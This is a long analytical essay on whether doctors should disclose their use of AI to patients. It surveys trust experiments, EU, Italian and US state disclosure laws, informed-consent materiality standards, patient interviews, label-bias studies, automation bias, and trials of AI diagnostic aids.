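Some supporters also argue that patients will find out sooner or later, and that doctors who hid their use of AI will then lose more trust than they would have lost by disclosing it.

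The main evidence comes from outside medicine. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how people react when somebody discloses using AI for work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments varied the task, from writing messages to analysis and art, and the person who had used AI, such as a supervisor, a subordinate or a professor.

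Disclosing AI use lowered trust throughout the experiments. Schilke and Reimann trace the loss to legitimacy, people's sense of whether a way of working is proper and accepted. Rewording the disclosure, making it mandatory and telling people about the AI beforehand all failed to prevent the loss. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought the AI accurate, but it did not disappear. In the last five experiments, disclosure did less damage to trust than exposure by a third party.

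So experiments support the first half of the prudential argument, that being found out is worse than disclosing. In their account for the University of Arizona, the two researchers describe a choice between risking a backlash and risking exposure. But we can't conclude the second half, that staying silent is therefore unwise, without knowing how likely exposure is.

Suppose Dr Marsh loses 0.6 points on a 7-point scale if she tells a patient, and 0.9 points if the patient hears it from somebody else. If p is the chance that the patient finds out, silence costs her 0.9p on average. Telling is cheaper only when

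0.9p > 0.6, or p > 0.67

The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any pair of losses. The smaller the extra loss of trust from being found out, the more likely discovery must be before doctors keep more trust by disclosing their AI use than by hiding it.

Patients seem to have rarely discovered medical AI so far. Only 16% of Pew's respondents said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure, while most doctors in the American Medical Association's survey were using it. But discovery becomes more likely over a long relationship. If a patient has a 10% chance of finding out each year, the cumulative chance passes two-thirds in the eleventh year. One news story can also reach all of a clinic's patients at once, and may make them doubt other clinics that did nothing wrong. The chance of discovery also depends on the tool, so the prudential argument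 for telling patients is weakest for the uses they are least likely to notice, such as looking up evidence.

It is unclear how far the results apply to doctors. The experiment by Reis and colleagues offers some reassurance because it found a disclosure penalty for doctors too, but its participants all read about the AI at the outset, so it provides no evidence on late discovery. Exposure may be less damaging in medicine because patients are used to doctors relying on machines, whereas a student may feel cheated by a professor whose grading was supposed to be personal judgement. But patients also tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and may take concealment harder. An experiment comparing patients who learn of a doctor's AI use from the doctor with those who learn of it from a newspaper could settle which effect is larger.

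Even a strong result would be unreliable support for disclosure, because a doctor who tells patients only for fear of getting caught has no reason to tell them once she is sure she won't be.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have acted on parts of this case, but they have set very different limits. The EU's rule on direct interaction with AI, published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 (Italian Parliament, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) covers AI in health care and has been in force since October 2025.

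In the United States, California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers messages to patients and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. In Texas, *S.B. No. 1188* took effect on 1 September 2025, and the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Law | Who must tell the patient | About what | When | Exemption if a clinician reviews the output |
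| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system's supplier, through its design | That the person is interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | None stated, but the duty covers only direct interaction |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7(3) | Not specified | The use of AI technologies | Not specified | None |
| California, AB 3030 | Health facility, clinic or doctor's office | That generative AI produced a message about the patient's health, and how to reach a human | In the message itself | Yes, if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it |
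| Texas, SB 1188 | The practitioner | The use of AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | Not specified | None; the practitioner must review AI-made records anyway |
| Texas, HB 149 | The provider of the service | AI used "in relation to" care | By the date of first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | None |

Suppose Dr Marsh uses AI to draft a visit note, to draft a reply that she checks before sending, and to suggest a likely diagnosis. What she has to tell her patients depends on where she practises.

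Article 50(1) would require nothing of the doctor. According to the European Commission, the duty applies only when an AI communicates with a person without a human intermediary, so it doesn't cover systems working in the background. It would apply to a chatbot on the clinic's website, but the duty would fall on the company that supplies the chatbot. Article 50's exemption for human review concerns text published to inform the public, and the Commission says a spelling check alone does not count as review.

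An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the article's last paragraph, on codes of practice, but did not change paragraph 1. The detailed guidance has taken longer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) were approved in draft on 20 July and were to be formally adopted once all the translations were ready.

In Italy she would probably have to disclose all three uses. Article 50 leaves room for national disclosure duties, and Article 7 of the Italian law gives patients a right to be told about the use of AI, whatever the use. It leaves every decision to the doctor but does not exempt uses that the doctor reviews. Article 13 goes further and requires professionals to explain which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, to secure the client's trust. The Italian Parliament thus assumed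 that disclosure supports trust, whereas the experiments found that it reduces trust in the short run.

The Italian rule is broad but loosely drafted. Article 7 does not specify who must inform patients or by when. Article 3 says the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which gives a clinic some basis for arguing that its duties are narrower than they appear. The law was still in force on 30 April 2026.

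In California, Dr Marsh could stay silent about all three uses of AI. The visit note and the suggested diagnosis are probably not "patient communications", and the drafted reply is exempt because she reads it. If the clinic sent AI-written explanations of test results straight to patients, each email would need a prominent disclaimer at the top. A chat or video would need one throughout, and a phone message would need one at both the start and the end. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or billing.

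The exemption gives doctors a reason to check what the software writes, which patients may value more than a disclaimer. Supporters of full disclosure can object that the software still wrote the words and the patient cannot know whether the doctor read them closely or only glanced at them. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the provision as existing law in an August agenda paper.

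In Texas, by contrast, reviewing the AI's work does not exempt a doctor from disclosure. SB 1188 requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it generates and to disclose its use, so Dr Marsh would have to mention the suggested diagnosis. Fines range from up to $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for knowingly exploiting health information for gain. The act refers to recommendations "based on a patient's medical record", so it is unclear whether it applies to a doctor who types a patient's details into a tool for looking up evidence.

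HB 149 is harder to interpret. Its health care clause applies whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to" care, which would cover all three of Dr Marsh's uses. But the clause requires providers to tell patients that they are interacting with an AI system, and her patients are not. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* takes the narrower view that the duty concerns care in which the patient "interacts with" AI. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to apply it to organisations that use AI in relation to care. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a provider first has 60 days to correct a violation, so a court may not resolve the question soon.

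Other states have their own rules. The American Medical Association lists a Utah law on clinical care and laws on mental health services in Illinois, Nevada and Utah, and notes that many of these bills deal with disclosure. All these American duties rest on state law, so Congress could override them.

### Whether a notice informs anyone

Critics of blanket disclosure say that a bare notice such as "This practice uses AI" is uninformative because it does not tell patients what the software does, how often it makes mistakes or whether the doctor checks it. HB 149 lets providers disclose through a link to a separate web page, which few patients are likely to open. Once every clinic uses AI, the notice will not help patients choose between doctors.

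Pew's figures give this some support. Among the 607 respondents who knew that a provider had used AI in their care, 22% understood extremely or very well how it was used, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all. The figures show that people often know AI was used without understanding its role. Pew did not ask how respondents had found out, however, so the survey cannot show that notices in particular fail.

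Supporters reply that this is an argument for better notices, and that silence leaves patients knowing even less. A patient who reads one vague sentence can at least ask what it means. Anaesthetists still tell patients about the anaesthetic, though few patients fully understand it. California's law requires the disclaimer to come with a way to reach a human, and Italy requires clear and exhaustive language, which rules out a single vague sentence.

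The reply is a good argument against saying nothing, but it means that the notice on the door is not enough. Patients also have limited attention, and if a clinic announces AI in scheduling, refills, notes, scans and diagnosis with equal emphasis, they may miss the announcement about diagnosis. Supporters can propose that clinics put the full list in writing and that doctors say aloud what affects the patient's treatment. Most of the British GPs who asked for consent to a scribe met few refusals, which shows that a spoken question is workable.

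## The case for telling patients only when AI affects a decision

Many lawyers and ethicists think doctors should have to mention AI only when it affects a patient's treatment. On this view, Dr Marsh should tell a patient about AI if it could change what the patient decides. Otherwise she doesn't have to mention it, just as she doesn't mention most of her equipment. A few writers go further and say doctors have no general duty to mention AI.

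### How to tell whether a fact is material

Informed consent law requires doctors to disclose only material facts, and US states disagree about whose judgement decides what is material. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would in the same circumstances, while others require them to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. If hardly any doctors mention the software they use, a doctor who says nothing about it may well meet the physician standard, even if patients would like to know.

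Under the patients' standard, a doctor can apply the test in three steps. She first identifies the decision the patient faces, such as whether to take a drug. She then asks what the AI contributed, for example by changing the recommendation or adding a risk. Finally, she asks whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would give that contribution any weight. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, quote a version from case law that ties the test to "deciding to accept or reject a recommended medical procedure". They also quote the ethicists Faden and Beauchamp, whose definition refers to the patient's own values, so a fact can be material to one patient but not another.

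Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, suggest more concrete questions. Does the output reach the patient, use identifiable data, change the recommendation or introduce an uncertain risk? They treat data protection as a separate issue because a clinic needs a lawful basis for processing a recording even if the recording doesn't affect treatment.

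American courts have decided few cases on AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says that consent doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. State laws, such as those in Texas, can require more.

### Four uses of AI, from a letter to a diagnosis

Suppose Dr Marsh writes a referral letter and has a program correct the grammar. If she rereads the letter before sending it, the program has changed neither the facts nor the advice, and the patient has nothing to decide. Koliou and colleagues think doctors may not need to tell each patient about this kind of editing, although the institution should be open about it in general.

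An AI scribe doesn't recommend anything either, but the patient still has to decide whether to let it record her. A reasonable patient could well care about being recorded, so the scribe is material to that decision even when it isn't material to the treatment. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) put scribes in a middle category, where the clinician needs the patient's agreement but doesn't have to go through every risk and alternative. They cite the privacy of the recording and the harm that a mistake in the notes can do later.

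Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that uses health records to find people likely to contract HIV. A doctor recommends preventive medication partly because of the result. The patient is healthy, and her estimated risk is a large part of the reason to take the drug, so she needs to know the estimate and how far to trust it. Koliou and colleagues would have the doctor disclose the AI as well. The use of AI probably matters less to her decision than the estimate's accuracy, since a risk score calculated by hand would need the same explanation.

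The case for disclosure is clearest when AI suggests a diagnosis that changes what the doctor does. If it leads her to order a biopsy for a rare disorder she would never have thought of, a reasonable patient would want to know where the idea came from. When the program only agrees with a diagnosis she has already reached, it changes nothing except perhaps her confidence.

Doctors can't always tell whether AI influenced a decision. People tend to defer to a machine's answer, a habit known as automation bias, and a doctor who saw an AI suggestion early may believe she would have reached the same conclusion alone. A rule that requires disclosure only when AI influences the doctor would be safer if it covered every suggestion she saw before deciding.

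### The two criteria of Mello, Char and Xu

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a rule for health care organisations in *JAMA* in 2025. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025) quotes their starting point, which is that doctors do not usually tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram (ECG) readers or summaries from UpToDate, an online reference work, even though these affect treatment. But many patients would think differently about care guided by AI. In one survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on it.

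The proposal has two criteria, according to *Consent All the Way Down*, a Stanford Law School essay critical of it. They are the risk that using the tool could cause physical harm and how much agency patients can exercise in response to a disclosure. Tools that score high on both require the patient's consent, those that score high on only one require notification, and those that score low on both require neither.

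Organisations are supposed to assess the risk that remains after a human has reviewed the output, considering the risk the tool poses, the chance that an error reaches the patient, and the severity of the harm. Patients can exercise agency by opting out or by behaving differently. For example, a patient who knows that software drafted an email may be more likely to question something odd in it, so Mello and colleagues recommend notification for such emails. California's law, by contrast, exempts them once a clinician has reviewed them.

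On these criteria, Dr Marsh's grammar check requires neither notification nor consent. A scribe requires at least notification, since the patient can refuse it. A suggested diagnosis also requires notification, because the patient can seek a second opinion, and it requires consent if the remaining risk is high. Risk estimates are harder to classify. Hospital patients cannot opt out of a sepsis alarm, so the need to tell them about it depends on how reliably the staff catch its mistakes. The hospital must mention the alarm unless the staff catch nearly all of them.

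*Consent All the Way Down* criticises this reliance on human review, which Mello and colleagues concede can fail through automation bias or lack of capacity. The essay also finds a tension between expecting patients to catch errors in AI-written messages and arguing that hospital patients already struggle with too much information. Few organisations can measure the risks involved. In a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident they could identify emerging AI risks. An organisation that can't assess a tool's risks will be tempted to put it in the category that requires no action.

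That temptation is the most serious problem, but full disclosure wouldn't solve it, because patients know even less than the hospital about how often a sepsis alarm is wrong. The essay recommends finding someone competent to evaluate the software for patients. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues propose a partial safeguard, which is for organisations to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, even when nobody has to tell a patient about a particular tool.

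Stein and colleagues' lowest level of disclosure still requires a written notice to patients, because some value knowing about AI even when they can't refuse it.

| Level | Mello, Char and Xu | Stein and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | Consent, if both risk and agency are high | Informed consent, for high-risk tools and for intermediate-risk tools that are risky to refuse |
| Middle | Notification, if only one is high | Assent (the patient is told and agrees), for intermediate-risk tools that are safe to refuse |
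| Lowest | Neither, if both are low | Disclosure in general materials such as a website, for low-risk tools |

The gap at the lowest level is narrower than it looks, because a hospital that followed Mello and colleagues' advice on general openness might well publish the same web page.

### The view that doctors have no general duty to tell

The philosopher Hatherley argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) that doctors have no duty to tell patients they use it. This leaves open whether telling them might still be prudent or admirable. He considers arguments for disclosure based on risk, autonomy, rights and materiality. The article concerns software that informs a doctor's decisions and does not keep learning after approval.

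One argument for telling patients is that AI can be biased or perform badly in a new hospital, so patients should choose whether to accept the risk. Hatherley answers that hospitals should restrict or withdraw a tool with serious faults, because asking patients to accept the faults shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could fix them. He adds that nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases. Spector-Bagdady and London agree about faulty tools, arguing that a patient's consent can't justify using software the doctor has good reason to think is unreliable. But even a sound tool carries ordinary risks, and neither argument shows that patients needn't be told about them.

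The argument from autonomy is that software can have values built into it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, prioritized treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality, and some patients would choose differently. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain such values too, and that patients are safe if the doctor knows about those values and discusses the options. This is a good reply when the doctor knows, but a doctor may have no idea how a program weighs one outcome against another.

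His answers to the argument from materiality vary in strength. He points out that patients' preferences can't create a duty by themselves. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse to see a gay doctor, but he would still have no duty to reveal his sexuality. This is a strong objection to inferring a duty directly from a survey or from the experiment by Reis and colleagues.

Hatherley also wrote that there was no evidence of aversion to people who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. Reis and colleagues have since found evidence of it, at least in people's stated intentions. Hatherley further argues that a reasonable patient would not share this aversion because it is irrational, but that holds only if the AI performs well enough for the doctor to rely on it.

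*Materiality and practicality*, a response to Hatherley, accepts his conclusion that disclosure should not be mandatory, "at least not in an upfront fashion", but raises problems with his reasoning. The qualification matters because a doctor who doesn't volunteer that they use AI can still owe an honest answer to a patient who asks.

Hatherley also warns that a duty to disclose could harm patients, because a hospital that had used an AI tool badly could point to the disclosure notice and claim to have done its part, though this is so far a prediction.

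### Sutures, reference books and AI

Surgeons seldom tell patients which suture they will use, and doctors look things up without mentioning it. Hatherley quotes Cohen's list of other undisclosed influences on a doctor's recommendation, including "vague memories from a medical school lecture" and how the doctor's last 30 patients fared. If doctors needn't disclose these, he sees no reason they should disclose AI.

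The comparison works best when the doctor asks a general question and judges the answer herself. Asking OpenEvidence for the usual dose of a drug differs little from looking it up in a book. Choosing between two equally effective sutures is usually just as unremarkable, but it can be material because some sutures contain animal tissue, which a patient may object to on religious grounds.

The comparison with a book is weaker when the patient's details go into the program, because a query or recording containing them may go to an outside company. Stein and colleagues list other differences. Doctors often can't explain an AI's output, and the evidence that such tools help patients is inconsistent. The tools also typically prompt the doctor to act and usually appear on the screen unrequested.

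Not all of this separates AI from older devices. An automatic ECG reader also interprets an individual patient's results, and doctors rarely mention it. Stein and colleagues themselves note that most doctors can't explain exactly how a CT scanner works but use it because it is reliable. Reliability is probably the difference that matters most. Unlike a chatbot the hospital installed last month, an AI tool with a long record and well-understood failures resembles the ECG reader. The comparison therefore justifies not telling patients about some AI tools, and it will justify this for more of them if the evidence for them improves.

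Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, prefer to compare AI with a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who plays a meaningful part in their care. The comparison fits a program that proposes a diagnosis much better than one that corrects spelling.

### What patients say when researchers ask at length

Surveys such as Pew's find large majorities in favour of disclosure, but interviews give people more room to explain their views and make exceptions. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) studied patients with localised prostate cancer at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. The researchers described a hypothetical tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and scans to help decide whether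 a patient needs a biopsy. Of the 51 patients who completed a questionnaire, 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted to use such tools for their own diagnosis, and another 45% were uncertain.

The researchers then spoke to 16 patients in interviews and focus groups. One compared his doctor to a plumber and said, "I don't ask what tool he uses." Another said "I would prefer to know", because he would then understand that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The 11 doctors they interviewed were divided too. Some thought respecting patients' autonomy required disclosure, particularly when AI contributes to a decision. A radiologist feared disclosure would "add confusion to the clarity of our report", and several doctors worried that AI's false alarms would make patients anxious and lead to unnecessary procedures.

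The man who made the plumber comparison was discussing a tool that would help decide on a biopsy, which is material by almost any standard. So under a rule based on materiality, doctors would sometimes inform patients who don't care to know. He also said he trusted his doctor, and 86% of the patients surveyed agreed that health care institutions provide the best quality of care. Patients with less trust in their hospital might answer differently.

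In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 42 participants in US focus groups discussed AI in heart care in writing over two days in late 2022. Two-thirds rated it important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In the discussion, however, some wanted to be told about AI in diagnosis, surgery and monitoring but didn't need to know about its use in scheduling. Participants also disagreed about consent. Some thought their agreement to treatment covered AI, some would give one broad consent, and others wanted to be asked every time.

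These exceptions suggest that asking people about "every" use of AI can overstate the demand for routine notices. Still, most people in Pew's national sample wanted to be told even when AI was used for scheduling. The focus groups help explain why people distinguish between scheduling and diagnosis, but they are weaker evidence of how many do.

### Whether a patient may refuse AI

Patients can want to know about AI without wanting to refuse it. Stein and colleagues surveyed members of patient advisory councils at a large hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. Most survey respondents were White and well educated. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI and 3.33, close to neutral, that patients should be able to opt out.

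What a patient can do with the information depends on the tool. She can have an AI scribe switched off without medical harm, and Physicians Practice (2026), a website for doctors, recommends offering this. She can ask for a second opinion on a suggested diagnosis or go to another practice, but she can do almost nothing about a sepsis alarm.

Refusing AI is riskier for patients when it improves their care. Stein and colleagues give the example of a chatbot shown to make psychotherapy for depression more effective. A patient who declines it may do worse, so they recommend that the clinician discuss that risk with her and then respect her choice.

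It is harder to say whether a patient may forbid Dr Marsh to use AI at all. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will take control of key institutions. Hatherley objects that patients have had no right to refuse managed care, in which insurers control treatment to limit costs, despite having rational concerns about it. A right to refuse AI might also require a hospital whose X-ray and MRI machines included AI to keep a second set without it. Ploug and Holm suggest that in such cases patients could demand only a reduction in AI use, but Hatherley thinks this concession undermines the reason for the right.

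Temsah and colleagues take a middle position on language models. They argue that a patient has a strong claim to keep AI away from her data or her care, but a weaker claim to have the hospital provide an alternative. If she asks Dr Marsh not to enter her records into a program, Dr Marsh can often comply. If she asks for a separate AI-free service with its own staff and systems, the hospital must also consider safety, fairness and cost. They add that refusing AI can be rational. For example, a patient from a group that is scarce in a model's training data may have good reason to doubt that it works for people like her.

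They advise clinicians to find out what the patient objects to, explain which uses of AI they can avoid and what that would involve (a slower review, for instance), and record what they and the patient agree on. Patients who refuse should not lose any care they would otherwise receive.

Such an agreement is hard to check, because the patient can't see some uses of AI, such as looking up evidence, and has to take Dr Marsh's word that she avoids them. Dr Marsh should therefore promise to avoid AI only if she is prepared to find the answer some other way.

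## Whether the distrust is a bias or reasonable caution

Patients who avoid Dr Marsh because she uses AI may be protecting themselves from careless medicine, or they may be giving up better care because of one line in an advertisement. Hatherley's argument that a reasonable patient would not mind depends on the distrust being irrational. People who share his opinion call the penalty a bias and say that patients rate good care lower because of its label. Others defend it as caution, because patients can't check how carefully a doctor reviews the software's output and so have some reason to treat AI use as a warning sign.

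### The same advice under different labels

The best evidence of bias comes from experiments that keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. An early example, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), reports two preregistered studies with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, each with a layperson's question and one answer. The topics were giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. A third of participants read that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had produced them together. The text was identical in every version. ChatGPT had drafted it, and a doctor had edited it and checked it for accuracy.

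The 1,050 people in the first study rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) when they believed it came from AI alone. The second study, of 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, had the same result. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had played any part in it (d of at least 0.31).

Participants rated advice from a doctor and AI together no higher than advice from AI alone. This is hard to explain as reasonable caution, because advice that a doctor has corrected should be safer than a chatbot's unchecked answer. Caution would explain the ratings only if participants assumed that the doctor had barely looked at the AI's advice.

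*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed 1,455 members of the Duke University health system's patient advisory committee. Each member read up to three invented messages from a patient to a doctor, each with a reply. One message asked for a prescription refill, another was about a side effect, and the third concerned a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written one set of replies in their usual manner, and GPT-3.5 had written the other. Any reply, whoever wrote it, could appear with a statement that the doctor wrote it, a statement that AI wrote it, or no statement, so some of the statements were false.

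On a 5-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the replies that AI had actually written. They also made people feel more cared for, by 0.43 points, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed. But labelling a reply as AI's lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as the doctor's, and by 0.09 points compared with leaving it unlabelled.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label depended on who had really written the reply, so the two effects can be added. AI writing raised scores by 0.30 points and the AI label lowered them by 0.13, so an honestly labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled doctor's reply. Most people were satisfied whichever label they saw, 78% with the AI label and 82% with the doctor's.

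The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 57, and four-fifths of those who reported their education had a degree. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models probably write better replies. It is harder to guess whether the penalty for the label is still as large as it was in 2023, since patients have had three more years to get used to AI.

### Whether the label is evidence

These experiments show that a label changes people's ratings, but not that people are wrong to let it. Most readers can't tell whether medical advice is correct, so they judge it by what they know about its source. Suppose a patient believes that doctors' answers are right 95% of the time and a chatbot's 85% of the time. Given those beliefs, she should trust an answer less if it comes from the chatbot than if the same answer comes from a doctor, though her estimates of their accuracy could be wrong.

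How a medical answer reads is a poor guide to its accuracy. PsyPost's *startling study finds people overtrust ai generated medical advice* describes an experiment in which participants couldn't reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, and were often willing to follow the harmful advice the AI gave. The Duke patients' preference for AI replies is therefore weak evidence that the replies were medically better. People who can't judge the content have more reason to consider the source.

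In Reis, Reis and Kunde's study, the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, which fits this explanation well. Readers can judge clarity without knowing who wrote the text. A general dislike of AI would probably have lowered that rating too. The lower rating for empathy is more ambiguous, because readers can see whether the words are kind but may also care whether anybody meant them.

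Whether the penalty is a bias depends on whether AI involvement is a sign of worse care. This is especially true of the October 2026 experiment, whose participants had no care to judge, only an advertisement.

### What a patient would need to know

AI advice helps when a doctor accepts a correct suggestion in a case she would have got wrong, and harms when she accepts a wrong suggestion in a case she would have got right. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 80% of difficult cases, the software is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Taking the software's advice could then correct her mistake in 17% of cases (0.20 × 0.85) and replace her right answer with a wrong one in 12% (0.80 × 0.15).

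If she accepts half of its suggestions in both situations, her accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points:

0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 12 = 2.5

If she accepts only a fifth of the useful corrections but 60% of the misleading suggestions, her accuracy falls by 3.8 points:

0.2 × 17 − 0.6 × 12 = −3.8

The software is equally good in both cases, but Dr Marsh uses it differently, and her patients can't see how she uses it. With these figures, AI makes her worse only if she accepts misleading suggestions at more than about 1.4 times the rate at which she accepts useful ones.

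### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI is consistently wrong. In two experiments, they analysed the answers of 223 people recruited through Prolific who said they were doctors. Each doctor decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. The doctors read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but both groups recovered at the same rate. After every decision the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered, so the doctors had plenty of evidence that the classification was wrong.

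| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug is useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recover with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' effectiveness score for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
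| Doctors' effectiveness score for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct score for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients in the "less sensitive" group. In the second, doctors believed a worthless drug worked, particularly for the patients the AI had picked out. The AI accounts for only part of that error, since the doctors overrated the drug for both groups. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

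Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no knowledge to check the classification against, and nobody had told them whether the system had been validated. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the effectiveness scores, which the doctors gave after seeing all 60 results. The experiments also had no comparison group that received the classification from a colleague or a guideline, so they can't show that doctors defer to AI in particular.

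Wrong suggestions can mislead doctors in familiar work too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

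Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Wrong but well-explained diagnoses influenced people with clinical training much less than people without it, but still had some effect on them. A doctor who reviews AI output is therefore a better safeguard than the patient's own judgement, though an imperfect one.

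Doctors may also have legal reasons to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research suggesting that these doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warning of the opposite risk. He says that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care and the patient is harmed, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. Patients can't tell whether either worry influenced the advice they got.

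### Whether AI improves doctors' decisions

Over-reliance is a reason to avoid doctors who use AI only if its bad suggestions do more harm than its good ones do good. Early results showed little effect in either direction. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed much of its potential benefit.

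A more recent simulation had a better result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen because they were hard to diagnose. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions on the screen and 62.3% of those without. Doctors working without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, which makes the AI seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

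Cusacovich and colleagues also looked for over-reliance. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, including those in which the doctor couldn't see them. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor had seen it and 38.8% if not. The 17-point gap is consistent with some doctors adopting the AI's mistakes, but there were too few wrong suggestions to rule out chance (p = 0.09). The doctors still did better overall with the AI than without it.

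How AI presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, the format of the advice had a large effect. Doctors who saw the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically reliable, although doctors with AI advice did better overall.

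The best evidence from real patients is a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. About half of the officers had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes as they typed. In a report from Michigan Public (2026), one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

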